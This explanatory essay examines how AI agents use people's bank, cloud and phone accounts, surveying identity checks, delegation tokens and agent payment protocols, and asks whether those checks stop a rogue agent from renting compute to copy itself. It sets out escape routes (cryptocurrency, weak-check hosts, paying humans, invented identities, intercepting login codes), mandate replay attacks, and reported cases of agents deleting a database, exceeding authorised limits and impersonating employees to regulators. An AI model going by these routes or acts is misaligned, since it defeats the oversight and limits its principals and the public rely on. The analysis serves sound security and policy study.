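# AI agents that act through a person's verified accounts, and what identity checks still block

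## What identity checks do and where an AI agent meets them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps by using websites, software tools and online accounts. Suppose a user asks one to rent a server, a computer in a cloud provider's data centre that customers hire by the hour. The agent has no account with the provider, so it goes to the sign-up page and fills in a name and an email address. The page also requires a mobile number that can receive a code, but the agent has no phone. The next page requires a payment card, and the bank that issues the card requires a passport and a live picture of a face before it will open an account. The agent can look for a way round each requirement, but most of them involve something that adults usually have and software doesn't.

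Now suppose the user gives the same agent a browser already logged in to the user's account with the provider. The agent picks a server and confirms the order, and the provider charges the card on file. Nobody asks for a passport, because the user showed one years ago to the bank that issued the card. A few minutes later the server is running, and the provider's records list the user as the customer. The user is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

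Some tests for dangerous AI abilities measure whether a model can sign up for services from scratch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for self-replication, the ability to make copies of themselves across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider as two of the skills involved. In 2025, models did best on simplified versions of such early steps. An agent that works through its user's accounts doesn't face the bank's identity check, and it can buy computing power by pressing a button.

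Checks that tie an account to a real, legally identifiable person or company form an identity barrier when they obstruct an AI agent. How much they still obstruct it depends on the check. When a user asks an agent to set up a server and keep it running, the agent may face four checks: proof of legal identity when the account is opened, authentication at login, authorisation of a single payment or action, and monitoring afterwards.

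### Proof of legal identity

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a bank or other provider verifies a customer's legal identity, usually when the customer opens an account. US law requires financial firms to do this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, cites the rule that each broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities) must "establish, document, and maintain" a written customer identification program as part of its defences against money laundering. By contrast, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes KYC for computing providers, such as cloud companies, as something researchers have proposed. So in the server example, the bank that issued the card, rather than the cloud provider, may be the one that verified the person's legal identity.

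The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules for a check of this kind, which it calls "identity proofing". *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as establishing, to some degree of assurance, a relationship between someone who uses an online service and a real-life person. The checker identifies the one person the applicant claims to be, and confirms that the document is genuine and that details such as the name and date of birth are accurate. The checker then confirms that the applicant is the document's true owner, which would be an awkward step for an agent. After that, the provider opens the account and attaches a means of logging in. The NIST rules cover only human beings, whereas a bank's KYC also covers companies.

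Identity checks vary in how much they prove. NIST sets three levels of assurance, and below them a category that doesn't require linking the applicant to a real person. At the lower two of the three levels, an applicant can complete the process remotely without staff attending, while the top level requires an attended session on site.

A passed check is good evidence that a particular person was behind the application on a particular day, but not of who will operate the account later or for what purpose. An organisation normally ties a person to an account only once, and the exceptions mostly arise when something goes wrong. A customer who loses access may have to repeat the identity proofing, and for accounts with the strongest protection the NIST rules can require a new biometric comparison. An owner who never loses a password may never face either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which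 proposes a legal and technical architecture for registering AI systems, says that an organisation dealing with a customer's agent does not know whether the customer authorised it, how far that authority reaches, or whether it is the same agent the customer set up. The organisation cannot learn any of this from a passport scan taken when the account was opened.

### Login, approval and monitoring

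NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as proving possession and control of one or more authenticators, such as a password or a security key, that belong to an account. A login therefore checks a secret or a device, and the service infers from that which person is logging in. This inference is fair for most purposes. The login volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same as last time's.

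Temoshok and colleagues sort logins into three levels of strength. The weakest accepts a single factor such as a password, the middle one requires two, and the strongest requires two factors including a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device. All three levels are designed to guard against theft, not to stop a user who willingly discloses a secret, and the paper says that in most cases very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. Even the uncopyable key probably helps less than it seems to. The user cannot give it to an agent, but can log in with it and then let the agent take over the session, the period of access that follows a login, because during a session the service recognises whatever software holds a shared secret.

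The same guidelines cover access tokens, which let an application use a service on someone's behalf. A service must not treat a token alone as a sign that the person is present, because the token may stay valid long after the person has left.

Authorisation is the decision about whether an action may go ahead. South and colleagues distinguish it from authentication using the example of an agent booking a flight. The user could paste card details into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within a budget, but the limit then holds only if the agent behaves reliably. Alternatively, the booking service could store the card itself and enforce a spending cap. The cap is part of the scope, meaning the limits on what a credential permits. In the server example, a $50 cap blocks a $5,000 machine regardless of who or what requests it.

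A spending cap that allows a $40 server for the user's website also allows a $40 server for something the user would have forbidden. Authorisation establishes that an action falls within limits someone set earlier, but not that the user wants this particular action. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives a technical reason why better credentials will not solve this problem. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

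The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues also allow, but don't require, a service to monitor signals during a session, such as the speed and timing of actions, typing rhythm, device, location and network address. If these point to fraud, the service should demand a new login, end the session or alert its staff.

Monitoring gives grounds for suspicion. An agent that runs in the user's own browser shares the user's device, location and network address, so the main clues left are pace and rhythm. Detecting an agent is also weak evidence of misuse, since many customers now want an agent there. Monitoring's one advantage over the earlier checks is that it covers conduct. It can also lead to revocation, which means cancelling a credential or closing an account so that it no longer works. A rented server, for example, is of little use once the provider has shut it off.

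### Three ways to hold an account

An agent can hold an account in its own name or an invented one, use an account that a principal lends it, or take an account without the owner's consent.

An AI agent can use its own name wherever nobody checks legal identity, but not at a bank. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent has no legal personhood, so any identity it has comes from a human or an organisation. To open a bank account on its own, an agent would have to impersonate a real person or invent one. NIST uses the term "synthetic identity fraud" for inventing a person from a combination of personal details. The tools for doing this have improved enough that NIST, in the July 2025 revision of its guidelines, added controls against forged media and against injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds a false image or video directly into the checking software. *How to Count AIs* proposes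 giving agents something like a name of their own. Each agent that takes economically significant actions would act under a registered entity, an "A-corp", which investigators could trace to a human principal if they needed to.

Businesses usually lend accounts to their agents. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which programs use much as people use passwords, and the rest let agents inherit credentials that belong to human staff. A principal may lend an account through a password, an open session, a token or a payment authorisation, each of which is then a delegated credential. A person who opens a new account for an agent is also lending it, even if the person never uses the account again.

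An agent takes over an account when, for example, it uses a password it found in a file or tricks the owner into revealing one. Login protections are meant to prevent this, and the stronger levels make it considerably harder.

If the agent does get hold of a working secret, though, its login looks the same to the service as one through a lent account. The service cannot observe whether the owner consented, but this tends to show later in how the owner reacts. An owner who finds a strange server on the bill will report it, and the NIST guidelines require a provider to cancel compromised credentials promptly. An owner who lent the account has no reason to complain until the agent does something unwelcome, and will never complain if the agent is doing what the owner secretly wants.

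### Misuse, human help and rogue agents

Whether any of these checks reduces a risk depends on the threat model, which is an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, how, and with what resources. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several threat models that end in humans losing control of AI systems. In one, which Cotra published in 2022, the cause is a model that becomes aware of its own situation and learns to do well in training without adopting its developers' intentions. Here, a threat model must also specify whose account the agent uses, because that determines which checks it will meet.

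*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) credits Shah and colleagues with a common scheme that sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately directing an agent, such as when a fraudster tells an agent to rent a server through the fraudster's own account and send fake invoices from it. A rogue agent is one that pursues ends no principal has authorised, for example by renting a server to run a copy of itself.

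A human-assisted pathway is a route to harm in which a person does a step for the agent, knowingly or not. For example, an agent might pay a freelancer to register a phone number, and the freelancer might think it is routine office work. The term applies regardless of whose goal the step serves, so a rogue agent can use a human-assisted pathway, and the freelancer who helps it isn't necessarily misusing anything.

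An agent that pursues an authorised end by forbidden means is a borderline case of a rogue agent. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which agents exceeded their authorised limits although the task was legitimate and solvable. The paper also cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when changes are not allowed. An agent can overstep in this way while using access that its principal gave it, without signing up as a stranger.

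### The claim under test

The claim that identity checks matter mainly against agents acting with no human behind them, and matter little where a person misuses or helps an agent, is pieced together from work on AI evaluation and digital identity. It is not any single author's thesis. A check can matter in two ways, by blocking an action or by leaving a record of who was responsible. A fraudster who uses a verified account gets past the block but still leaves a name on record. Temoshok and colleagues list accountability for high-risk actions among the reasons for identity proofing.

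The argument that identity checks still stop an agent acting alone is also a reconstruction. It depends on the agent having no document, face or legal standing of its own. The opposing argument is that these obstacles largely disappear once a person supplies the identity. Temoshok and colleagues come close to this view when they write that virtually nothing can be done at login about users who collude with attackers, though they are discussing people who share credentials in general.

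Others think the barrier is moving from opening an account to using it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person stands behind it and what it may spend, and would then keep monitoring it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise treats these checks as the equivalent for agents of banks' checks on customers. There is also an objection, again a reconstruction, to the whole idea of an agent "acting alone". An agent that goes rogue while at work may already hold somebody's credentials, and would then not need to open an account.

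## How an AI agent comes to use a person's bank, cloud and phone accounts

People give agents access to their accounts in many ways, from a password typed into a chat window to a signed statement that covers one purchase. The method determines whether the service can tell the agent from the person, which limits the service can enforce, and how the person can revoke access.

South (2025) distinguishes impersonation from delegation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. An agent impersonates its user when the service can't tell the two apart. This need not involve deceit, since the user may have set it up that way. In delegation, the agent proves what the user has allowed it to do, and the service can see that the agent is not the user. According to South, services in 2025 often couldn't distinguish agents' actions from their users'.

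### Passwords and logged-in browsers

The quickest methods are to give the agent a password or to let it work in a browser where the user is already logged in. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, takes the second approach, which Amazon has challenged in court.

When an agent operates the visible page of a service, its clicks appear to come from the customer. Many services also offer an API, a formal interface for programs, where they can give each program its own permissions. South points out that an agent using the visible page bypasses all of those controls.

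An agent with a user's login can generally do whatever the user can. At a bank, this may include making payments, although the bank may ask for extra confirmation and its terms may forbid sharing the password. The user can tell the agent to stay within certain limits, and the agent's developer can block some websites, but the service receives no information about either restriction. South and colleagues give the example of a physician who lets a text-only agent log in to a telemedicine portal. The portal is built for users with a physician's full abilities, so it doesn't flag the agent for skipping a specialist's video assessment and basing a diagnosis on the text.

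To revoke this kind of access, the user changes the password and ends all open sessions. The second step is needed because some services keep existing sessions alive after a password change. If the agent and the user share one session, the service can't easily cut off the agent alone.

### Cloud keys and phone numbers

Software developers often control a cloud account with an access key, a type of API key. An agent with the key can rent a server without using the login page. The provider's records show which key was used for each request, so the customer can identify the agent's actions only if the agent has its own key. Many agents don't (see the figures on shared keys in the previous section).

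A customer can limit what a cloud key allows, for example by letting it start small servers but not delete data. Permission to create more keys deserves particular care, because an agent that has it can make a spare key that may keep working after the customer cancels the original. Cancelling a key also doesn't switch off servers that the agent has already started.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter alternative called workload identity. A service inspects a running program and gives it a short-lived certificate, so the provider knows which program is calling.

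A phone account matters mainly because it opens other accounts. Many services text a code to the customer's number at login, and many accept such a code from a customer who has forgotten the password. They take a correct code to mean that the customer has the phone. An agent can get the code if the user reads it out, if the user's texts also appear on the computer where the agent works, or if the agent runs on the phone with permission to read messages.

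An agent's access to text messages is hard to limit because permission to read them usually covers all of them, including codes from the bank. An agent that can log in to the mobile carrier's website may also be able to move the user's number to another SIM card, so that the codes go to a different phone. If the user withdraws the agent's access to messages, it can no longer see new codes, but this doesn't undo any password resets it has already made.

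### Read-only connections

A user can also let an agent see an account without giving it the password, usually through OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one service access a user's data at another. In an example from South and colleagues, an online calendar reads the user's itinerary from an airline. The user logs in with the airline and approves the request, and the airline gives the calendar a token to access the itinerary. A budgeting app can read bank transactions in much the same way.

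The bank knows which registered application holds the token, but not necessarily that an AI agent is using it. The bank can make the token read-only and enforce this in ordinary software, so a payment request fails however the agent words it. The user can usually revoke the token from a list of connected applications, though the application may keep data it has already copied.

A person who gives an agent "read-only" access to their email may also be giving it control of other accounts. The agent can read the login codes and password-reset links that arrive in the inbox, and it can use them wherever an email is enough to recover an account.

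Many agents reach accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside data and tools. MCP separates "resources", which are read-only data, from "tools", which let the model take actions. South records that MCP began without authentication and that its community later settled on OAuth 2.1. As of October 2025, MCP had not fully standardised how the server in the middle logs in to the final service, such as GitHub. Developers often built their own login methods, and their choices determined what the final service could learn about the agent or the user.

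### Tokens that name the user and the agent

An "on-behalf-of" token identifies both the user and the agent. A common format names the user in the subject field and the agent in the actor field, which Otsuka and colleagues call the "act" claim. Other fields specify which service should accept the token, which actions it permits, and when it expires. The issuer signs the token so that any change to it can be detected. If the token names only the user, the agent impersonates the user, and the service cannot tell from the token that an agent is acting. If it names both, the service can apply special rules to agents, record which agent acted, and block one agent without locking out the user.

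South and colleagues build their proposal for "authenticated delegation" on the same idea. They want any third party to be able to verify three facts: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the agent needs. The user first logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people when they log in elsewhere, and registers the agent there. The agent's developer could automate the registration. The proposal then uses three tokens:

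- The user's ID token carries information about the human user. The identity provider signs it, as it does for everyday logins.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent, and may also describe its abilities, its limitations and its links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens. It should state when it expires or where a service can check for revocation, and it can also state the agent's goal and scope and give an address for logs.

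The link to a specific human is only as reliable as the identity provider's knowledge of that human. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a robust digital identity, so a delegation token can be valid without any KYC check. The scheme also depends on agents presenting their tokens. An agent that instead works through a logged-in browser still looks like its user.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on the resources an agent can use, such as a folder or a database, from limits on its tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can reliably keep an agent out of a folder, but open-ended tasks are hard to define as rules. They suggest that a language model translate the user's plain instructions into formal access rules, which the user then reviews. They also warn against asking the user to approve every action, because people who see too many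 prompts start approving them without reading.

An agent may also pass work to another agent, and each handover should narrow the permitted actions. OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several handovers.

### Signed payment mandates

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) because it believes today's payment systems are designed for a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 supplements or replaces that click with mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised.

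AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. In its final form, each mandate contains a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the items or the price. A mandate for one checkout therefore fails verification if someone presents it with another.

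If the user is present, they approve the finished checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not rely on a language model. If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates in advance, with constraints such as a maximum price. An open mandate includes the agent's public key, so only the agent with the matching private key can use it. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase, and the companies involved check it against the constraints. They can see that an agent signed and that a user authorised it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, but its main specification does not include a step for cancelling a mandate early.

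In early 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay reported in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that AP2 did not require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been used. Somebody who copied a valid mandate, or a faulty agent that kept retrying, could therefore use it again until it expired. In their simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the replayed or redirected mandates, while one that also used one-time numbers and checked the mandate against the merchant and task stopped all of them.

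Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, added defences against replay. It also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless a merchant or payment company has rejected the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so merchants and payment companies still need their own records of which mandates have been used. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that version 0.2 still did not enforce the freshness of one-time numbers or the limits on payees.

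In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled four protocols and used software to search for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a bad outcome. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2. In one of the AP2 cases, a user's mandate lists a permitted merchant but leaves its ID field empty, so AP2's sample code compares names and websites and accepts a different merchant with the same details. They caution that the 40 inconsistencies are not demonstrated vulnerabilities in live systems.

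Even a valid signature doesn't show how the agent chose the purchase. An attacker can plant false information in a product catalogue or a tool's output, and the agent may then put together a purchase the user wouldn't have wanted. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated attacks for all eight on their own testbed, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. A user who reads the trusted surface carefully may catch a bad purchase. If the user is away, they are protected only by the constraints they set beforehand.

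### Payment tokens and registered agents

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets an AI agent place an order while the shop keeps its own checkout and payment company. Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, a buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT, and the shop's payment company receives the details along with limits on the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The payment company returns a token that carries these limits, and OpenAI forwards it to the shop at checkout. The shop can accept or decline orders from particular agents, according to the protocol's website. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout was the first product to use ACP. The company Eco writes that Instant Checkout closed in March 2026 but that the protocol continued.

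The payment company Stripe provides one such token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the seller never sees the full card number, but may see risk scores, including the likelihood that a bot is using the credential. The agent sets the maximum amount and the expiry time, and can revoke the token at any time. These limits protect the buyer from a seller who overcharges, but they offer less protection from a faulty agent, because the agent sets them.

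ACP also has replay problems. Its ordinary web interface requires an identifier so the shop can recognise a repeated request, but the identifier is optional in the version for agents that connect through MCP. In Jiang and colleagues' model, replaying a request without the identifier could repeat both the payment and the order.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, addresses the earlier problem of how a merchant can distinguish a welcome shopping agent from an unwanted bot (Visa, 2025). An approved agent can tell the merchant that it intends to browse or buy, whether the consumer is already a customer, and how it will pay. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lists three questions for the merchant: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific authenticated user, and whether it carries valid instructions for the purchase.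 These closely match the three facts in the proposal by South and colleagues.

According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's main job is to validate the agent's signature. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare can do this for the merchant. Cloudflare confirms that the request has a signature, looks up the agent's public key in Visa's directory, and checks that the signature is within its time limit (one hour in their example). It then rejects the request if it has recently seen the same one-time number, reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, reconstructs the signed text, and verifies the signature.

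These seven checks show a merchant that a Visa-registered agent sent the request. Visa presents the agent's signature as proof of the user's permission, but none of the checks involves a statement signed by the user, so a merchant relying on them alone has to trust the agent about what the user wanted. The protocol has further signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment. Visa could presumably revoke an agent's standing by removing its key from the directory, but a validator with a stored copy of the key might accept it for a while longer.

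Agents can also pay for data or computing without a card. Under the x402 protocol, a server responds to a request with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment from a digital wallet. Jiang and colleagues cite more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period. The user's control then depends mostly on how much money is in the wallet and which payments the wallet will sign.

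### Accounts built for agents

An organisation can also create a separate account for an agent. The simplest way is to use the directory that gives employees access to company systems and removes that access when they leave. The agent then has its own permissions and log, and an administrator can disable its account without affecting anyone else.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a more elaborate version from their company, ChainIT. A verified person or organisation registers the agent and records its permitted purpose and payees, the limits on each payment and on total spending, and the period when it may act. The agent can propose a payment but does not have unrestricted access to the account's credentials. If the payment falls within the limits, a separate control system issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction. A new payee or a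 larger sum requires biometric approval from a person.

The system rechecks the agent's authority at each transaction, because a signature can remain valid after the agent's sponsor has lost the right to give it orders. It also sets aside part of the budget before each payment, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the last $40. The vendor is describing its own design, but the description shows how much control a service can have over an agent's account if it builds the account for that purpose.

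### A $40 server bought two ways

Suppose the user from the previous section wants a $40 server for one month and gives the agent the password to the cloud account. The provider checks the password when the agent logs in. If the provider also texts a code, the user gives it to the agent. The agent chooses the server, and the provider checks that the order is within the account's usual limits, then charges the card on file. The bank that issued the card checks that the card is valid, that there is enough money and that the payment doesn't look like fraud. Neither the provider nor the bank checks whether an agent placed the order or whether the user agreed to spend $40.

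If the provider accepts AP2 mandates, the user can sign open mandates before going to bed. These allow one purchase from this provider for up to $50 and expire in the morning. The agent selects the server, and the provider signs a checkout for $40. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. The company checks the signatures, the agent's key, the expiry time and the $50 limit, then issues a payment credential. The provider checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed and meets the user's constraints. The payment processor then checks that the credential is for this checkout, and the card issuer runs its usual checks.

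Neither purchase triggers a new KYC check, and both succeed. The methods differ more when the agent does something else:

| What the agent does | With the shared password | With the signed mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a $5,000 server | Succeeds unless the provider's limits or the card issuer stop it | The credential provider refuses |
| Pays $40 to another merchant | Succeeds if the agent can also use an account there | Fails, provided the verifiers identify merchants reliably |
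| Submits the $40 order twice | The provider may charge twice | The second order fails if the verifiers record used mandates |
| Runs a copy of itself on the $40 server | Succeeds until somebody notices | Succeeds until somebody notices |

The mandates govern only the purchase. Once the server is running, the user or the provider has to shut it down, however it was paid for. But in a dispute, the record left by the shared password looks as if the user placed the order, while the mandates and their receipts show that the user approved a $50 limit and that the agent's key signed for a particular $40 server.

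## The case that identity checks still stop an agent acting alone

Both ways of buying the $40 server depend on a user who has a cloud account and a payment card. A rogue agent acting alone has neither. It might be a copy of a model running on a computer that nobody is watching, with no one to lend it an account. It needs computing power to keep running, and to buy that it needs money in a form that a provider will accept.

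The strongest argument that identity checks stop an agent acting alone is that an agent with no legal person behind it cannot lawfully open a bank account, and most large purchases of computing power require one. The agent would then have to deceive a bank, steal, or find a seller who doesn't require a bank account. Each of these is harder than clicking "buy" in a principal's browser, or yields less.

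### Why a bank refuses by default

A survey on the right to a payment account, published by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes two conflicting duties. Banks must offer a basic payment account to consumers who live legally in the European Economic Area, but they must also refuse an account when they can't learn enough about a customer to manage the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. This lack of information is usually why banks turn consumers down or close their accounts. For example, a bank may be unable to establish who the person is, or the person may not answer its questions.

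So banks turn away real people, some of whom have a legal right to an account. An agent has no such right and no legal identity to prove. The rule binds the bank, which matters because a rogue agent may not care whether it breaks the law. The bank doesn't have to work out that the applicant is software, since weak proof of identity is enough reason to refuse.

Still, an agent willing to lie could open an account unlawfully if the bank's identity check failed to spot a forgery.

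Banks also serve companies, but anti-money-laundering rules generally require them to identify the people who own or control a company. Products sold as accounts for agents don't remove this requirement. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports on one from the payments company Ant International. Despite the headline, the customer is a business, and agents can use its account under set permissions.

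### How much computing power the agent needs

The claim about large purchases is less certain, and it depends on what the agent is trying to run. A $40 server is far too small for a leading model, which needs several specialised AI chips and may not fit on a machine with eight. If one chip rents for $2 an hour, an eight-chip machine costs about $11,700 a month. A hundred copies, each on its own machine, would cost more than $1 million a month. A provider selling that much capacity will normally want a signed contract or a bank transfer, and has good reason to find out who is paying.

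An agent would need fewer resources if it copied only the software around the model, such as its instructions and tools, and kept calling the model through the developer's API. A cheap server can run that software, but the API usually requires a paid account too, which the developer can close.

The claim covers only "most" large purchases, however, and a rogue agent would look for the exceptions.

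### What the RepliBench results say about identity

RepliBench is AISI's set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, which cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

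AISI also compared the five top-scoring models by stage in the third quarter of 2025. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at replicating onto the computers and keeping the copy running there (persistence).

This appears to count against the identity argument, because models did best at the stage that involves banks and cloud providers and struggled at stages that are mostly engineering. If the results carried over directly to the real world, identity checks would not have been the main obstacle for agents in 2025.

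But AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The simplification probably distorts some stages more than others. An evaluator can ask a model to install software on a real server, because the software works the same way in a test. But the evaluator can't reasonably let a model defraud a real bank, so a test of identity checks needs a stand-in. Success against a stand-in shows that the model can carry out the steps of an application, but it is weak evidence that a real bank would accept the application.

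AISI doesn't report a separate result for passing a KYC check, which adds to the uncertainty. Its overall rate is an average across tasks, so a model could score 60% while failing one task every time. That would matter in practice because self-replication requires several steps in sequence. If an agent has one try at each of four steps and an independent 60% chance of passing each, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If a real bank always refuses the agent and there is no other way to get computing power, the chance is zero, however good the agent is at the other steps.

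RepliBench therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that identity is the step where agents fail. It does undermine the simpler claim that models lack the skill to shop for servers and handle money. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being asked.

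These results are also more than a year old, and the later stages have since become less of an obstacle. In tests by Palisade Research, leading models' success rate at hacking into computers and copying themselves onto them rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder. An agent that takes over a computer this way never faces a seller's identity check, so the identity argument applies only to computing power that an agent buys.

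### Who opened the accounts for agent-run businesses

Several agents have run small businesses, most of them set up by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that agents are running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. But in each trial a company supplied the things that required a legal person. The argument that identity checks still stop an agent acting alone would be much weaker if the agents had obtained their own premises, bank accounts and staff contracts.

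Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, ran the shop. It found suppliers, set prices and created links for customers to pay in advance. Anthropic gave it no way to make payments itself, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Claudius also tried to hire an Anthropic employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to employ people.

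Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, much more freedom. Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Sherwood News reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, and blooloop reports that the company gave Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number and an email address. *On Running a Real Business*, a first-person account in the agent's voice, also lists a bank account among Luna's tools. Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished. If something went wrong, the landlord and the card issuer could pursue Andon Labs.

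The trial in Stockholm went further. At Andon Café, people make the coffee and an agent called Mona manages the business (Brooks, *The barista is human*, 2026). Andon Labs again signed the lease before handing over control. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona drew up a task list that included registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit, then advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose two baristas. Andon Labs formally employs them, according to Fortune. A registered firm called Vectorview AB operates the café, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

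The identity checks Mona faced when dealing with the authorities varied from one service to the next. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of how Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to their customers. The police returned the first application because Mona had drawn the site plan without having seen the street, but they later granted the permit. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Ordinary email offers little protection against this, since anyone can sign a message with any name.

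These trials give the identity argument only modest support. Andon Labs provided the main accounts and contracts, so the trials did not test whether Luna or Mona could have obtained them alone. Anthropic kept Claudius from making payments so that a human would stay in control, not because an identity check blocked it. The trials do show how often an ordinary business needs a legal person, even when an agent makes most of the decisions. Petersson's phrase "no human decision-makers" describes who runs the business, not who is legally responsible for it.

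The café is also a useful guide to how much an agent can earn with this kind of help. It took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. At that rate it would take in roughly $10,000 a month before wages, rent and ingredients. That is less than the assumed rent of one eight-chip machine. An agent may earn more from other work, especially work it can do entirely online.

### Cryptocurrency and services with weak checks

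The most direct objection is that an agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a bank account. A cryptographic key controls the wallet, and software can generate that key without anyone's permission, so no company has to accept the agent as a customer.

The tools for agents to use such wallets already exist. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed MCP servers for finance and sorted them into five levels by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let agents carry out actions such as transferring cryptocurrency, with the sharpest rise in the final month. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the tools worked as described. The heavy use of x402, the payment protocol from the previous section, suggests that at least some payments of this kind by agents go through.

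An agent can use cryptocurrency to buy data, small servers and calls to other companies' APIs, and some sellers will also rent out AI chips for it. That could be enough to keep a modest program online for a long time. It could also pay for the cheap half of the arrangement described earlier, in which the agent copies its tools and calls the model through an API.

An agent tends to face identity checks when it moves money between cryptocurrency and the rest of the economy. In countries that regulate them, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money generally have to verify their customers. An agent can earn or steal cryptocurrency instead of buying it, but if a seller wants a bank transfer, the agent still needs an exchange to convert it. Most cryptocurrency transactions are also public, so investigators can often trace the money to an exchange that has verified its customer. The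 companies behind some stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze the coins in a particular wallet.

An agent can also use services with weak identity checks, but the accounts it gets there are fragile. Many websites require only an email address, so an agent can open an account under an invented name. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents did this. Some small hosting companies require little more, but a host that accepts a $40 order without questions may ask some about an order a hundred times as large. The data centres and network operators that a small host depends on also know who the host is and can press it to remove a customer.

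These limits restrict an agent's growth far more than its survival. An agent that needs one small server for a week may never face a serious identity check, but one that wants hundreds of AI chips for months has to pass a large provider's identity checks, or spread its purchases across many small providers and risk losing some of them. The argument would be much weaker if a company rented out large numbers of AI chips for cryptocurrency without asking who the customer was, because an agent with enough money could then grow without a bank account for as long as that company had chips to spare.

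An agent with cryptocurrency could also offer it to someone who already has bank and cloud accounts, in return for placing the agent's orders. If that person agreed, the agent would not have to pass either company's identity check.

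## The case that identity checks do little when a person supplies the identity

Nobody has to pay a fraudster to place an agent's orders if the fraudster is already directing the agent. The argument that identity checks do little when a person supplies the identity runs as follows:

1. Someone who wants to misuse an agent already has a legal identity, or can borrow, buy or steal one.
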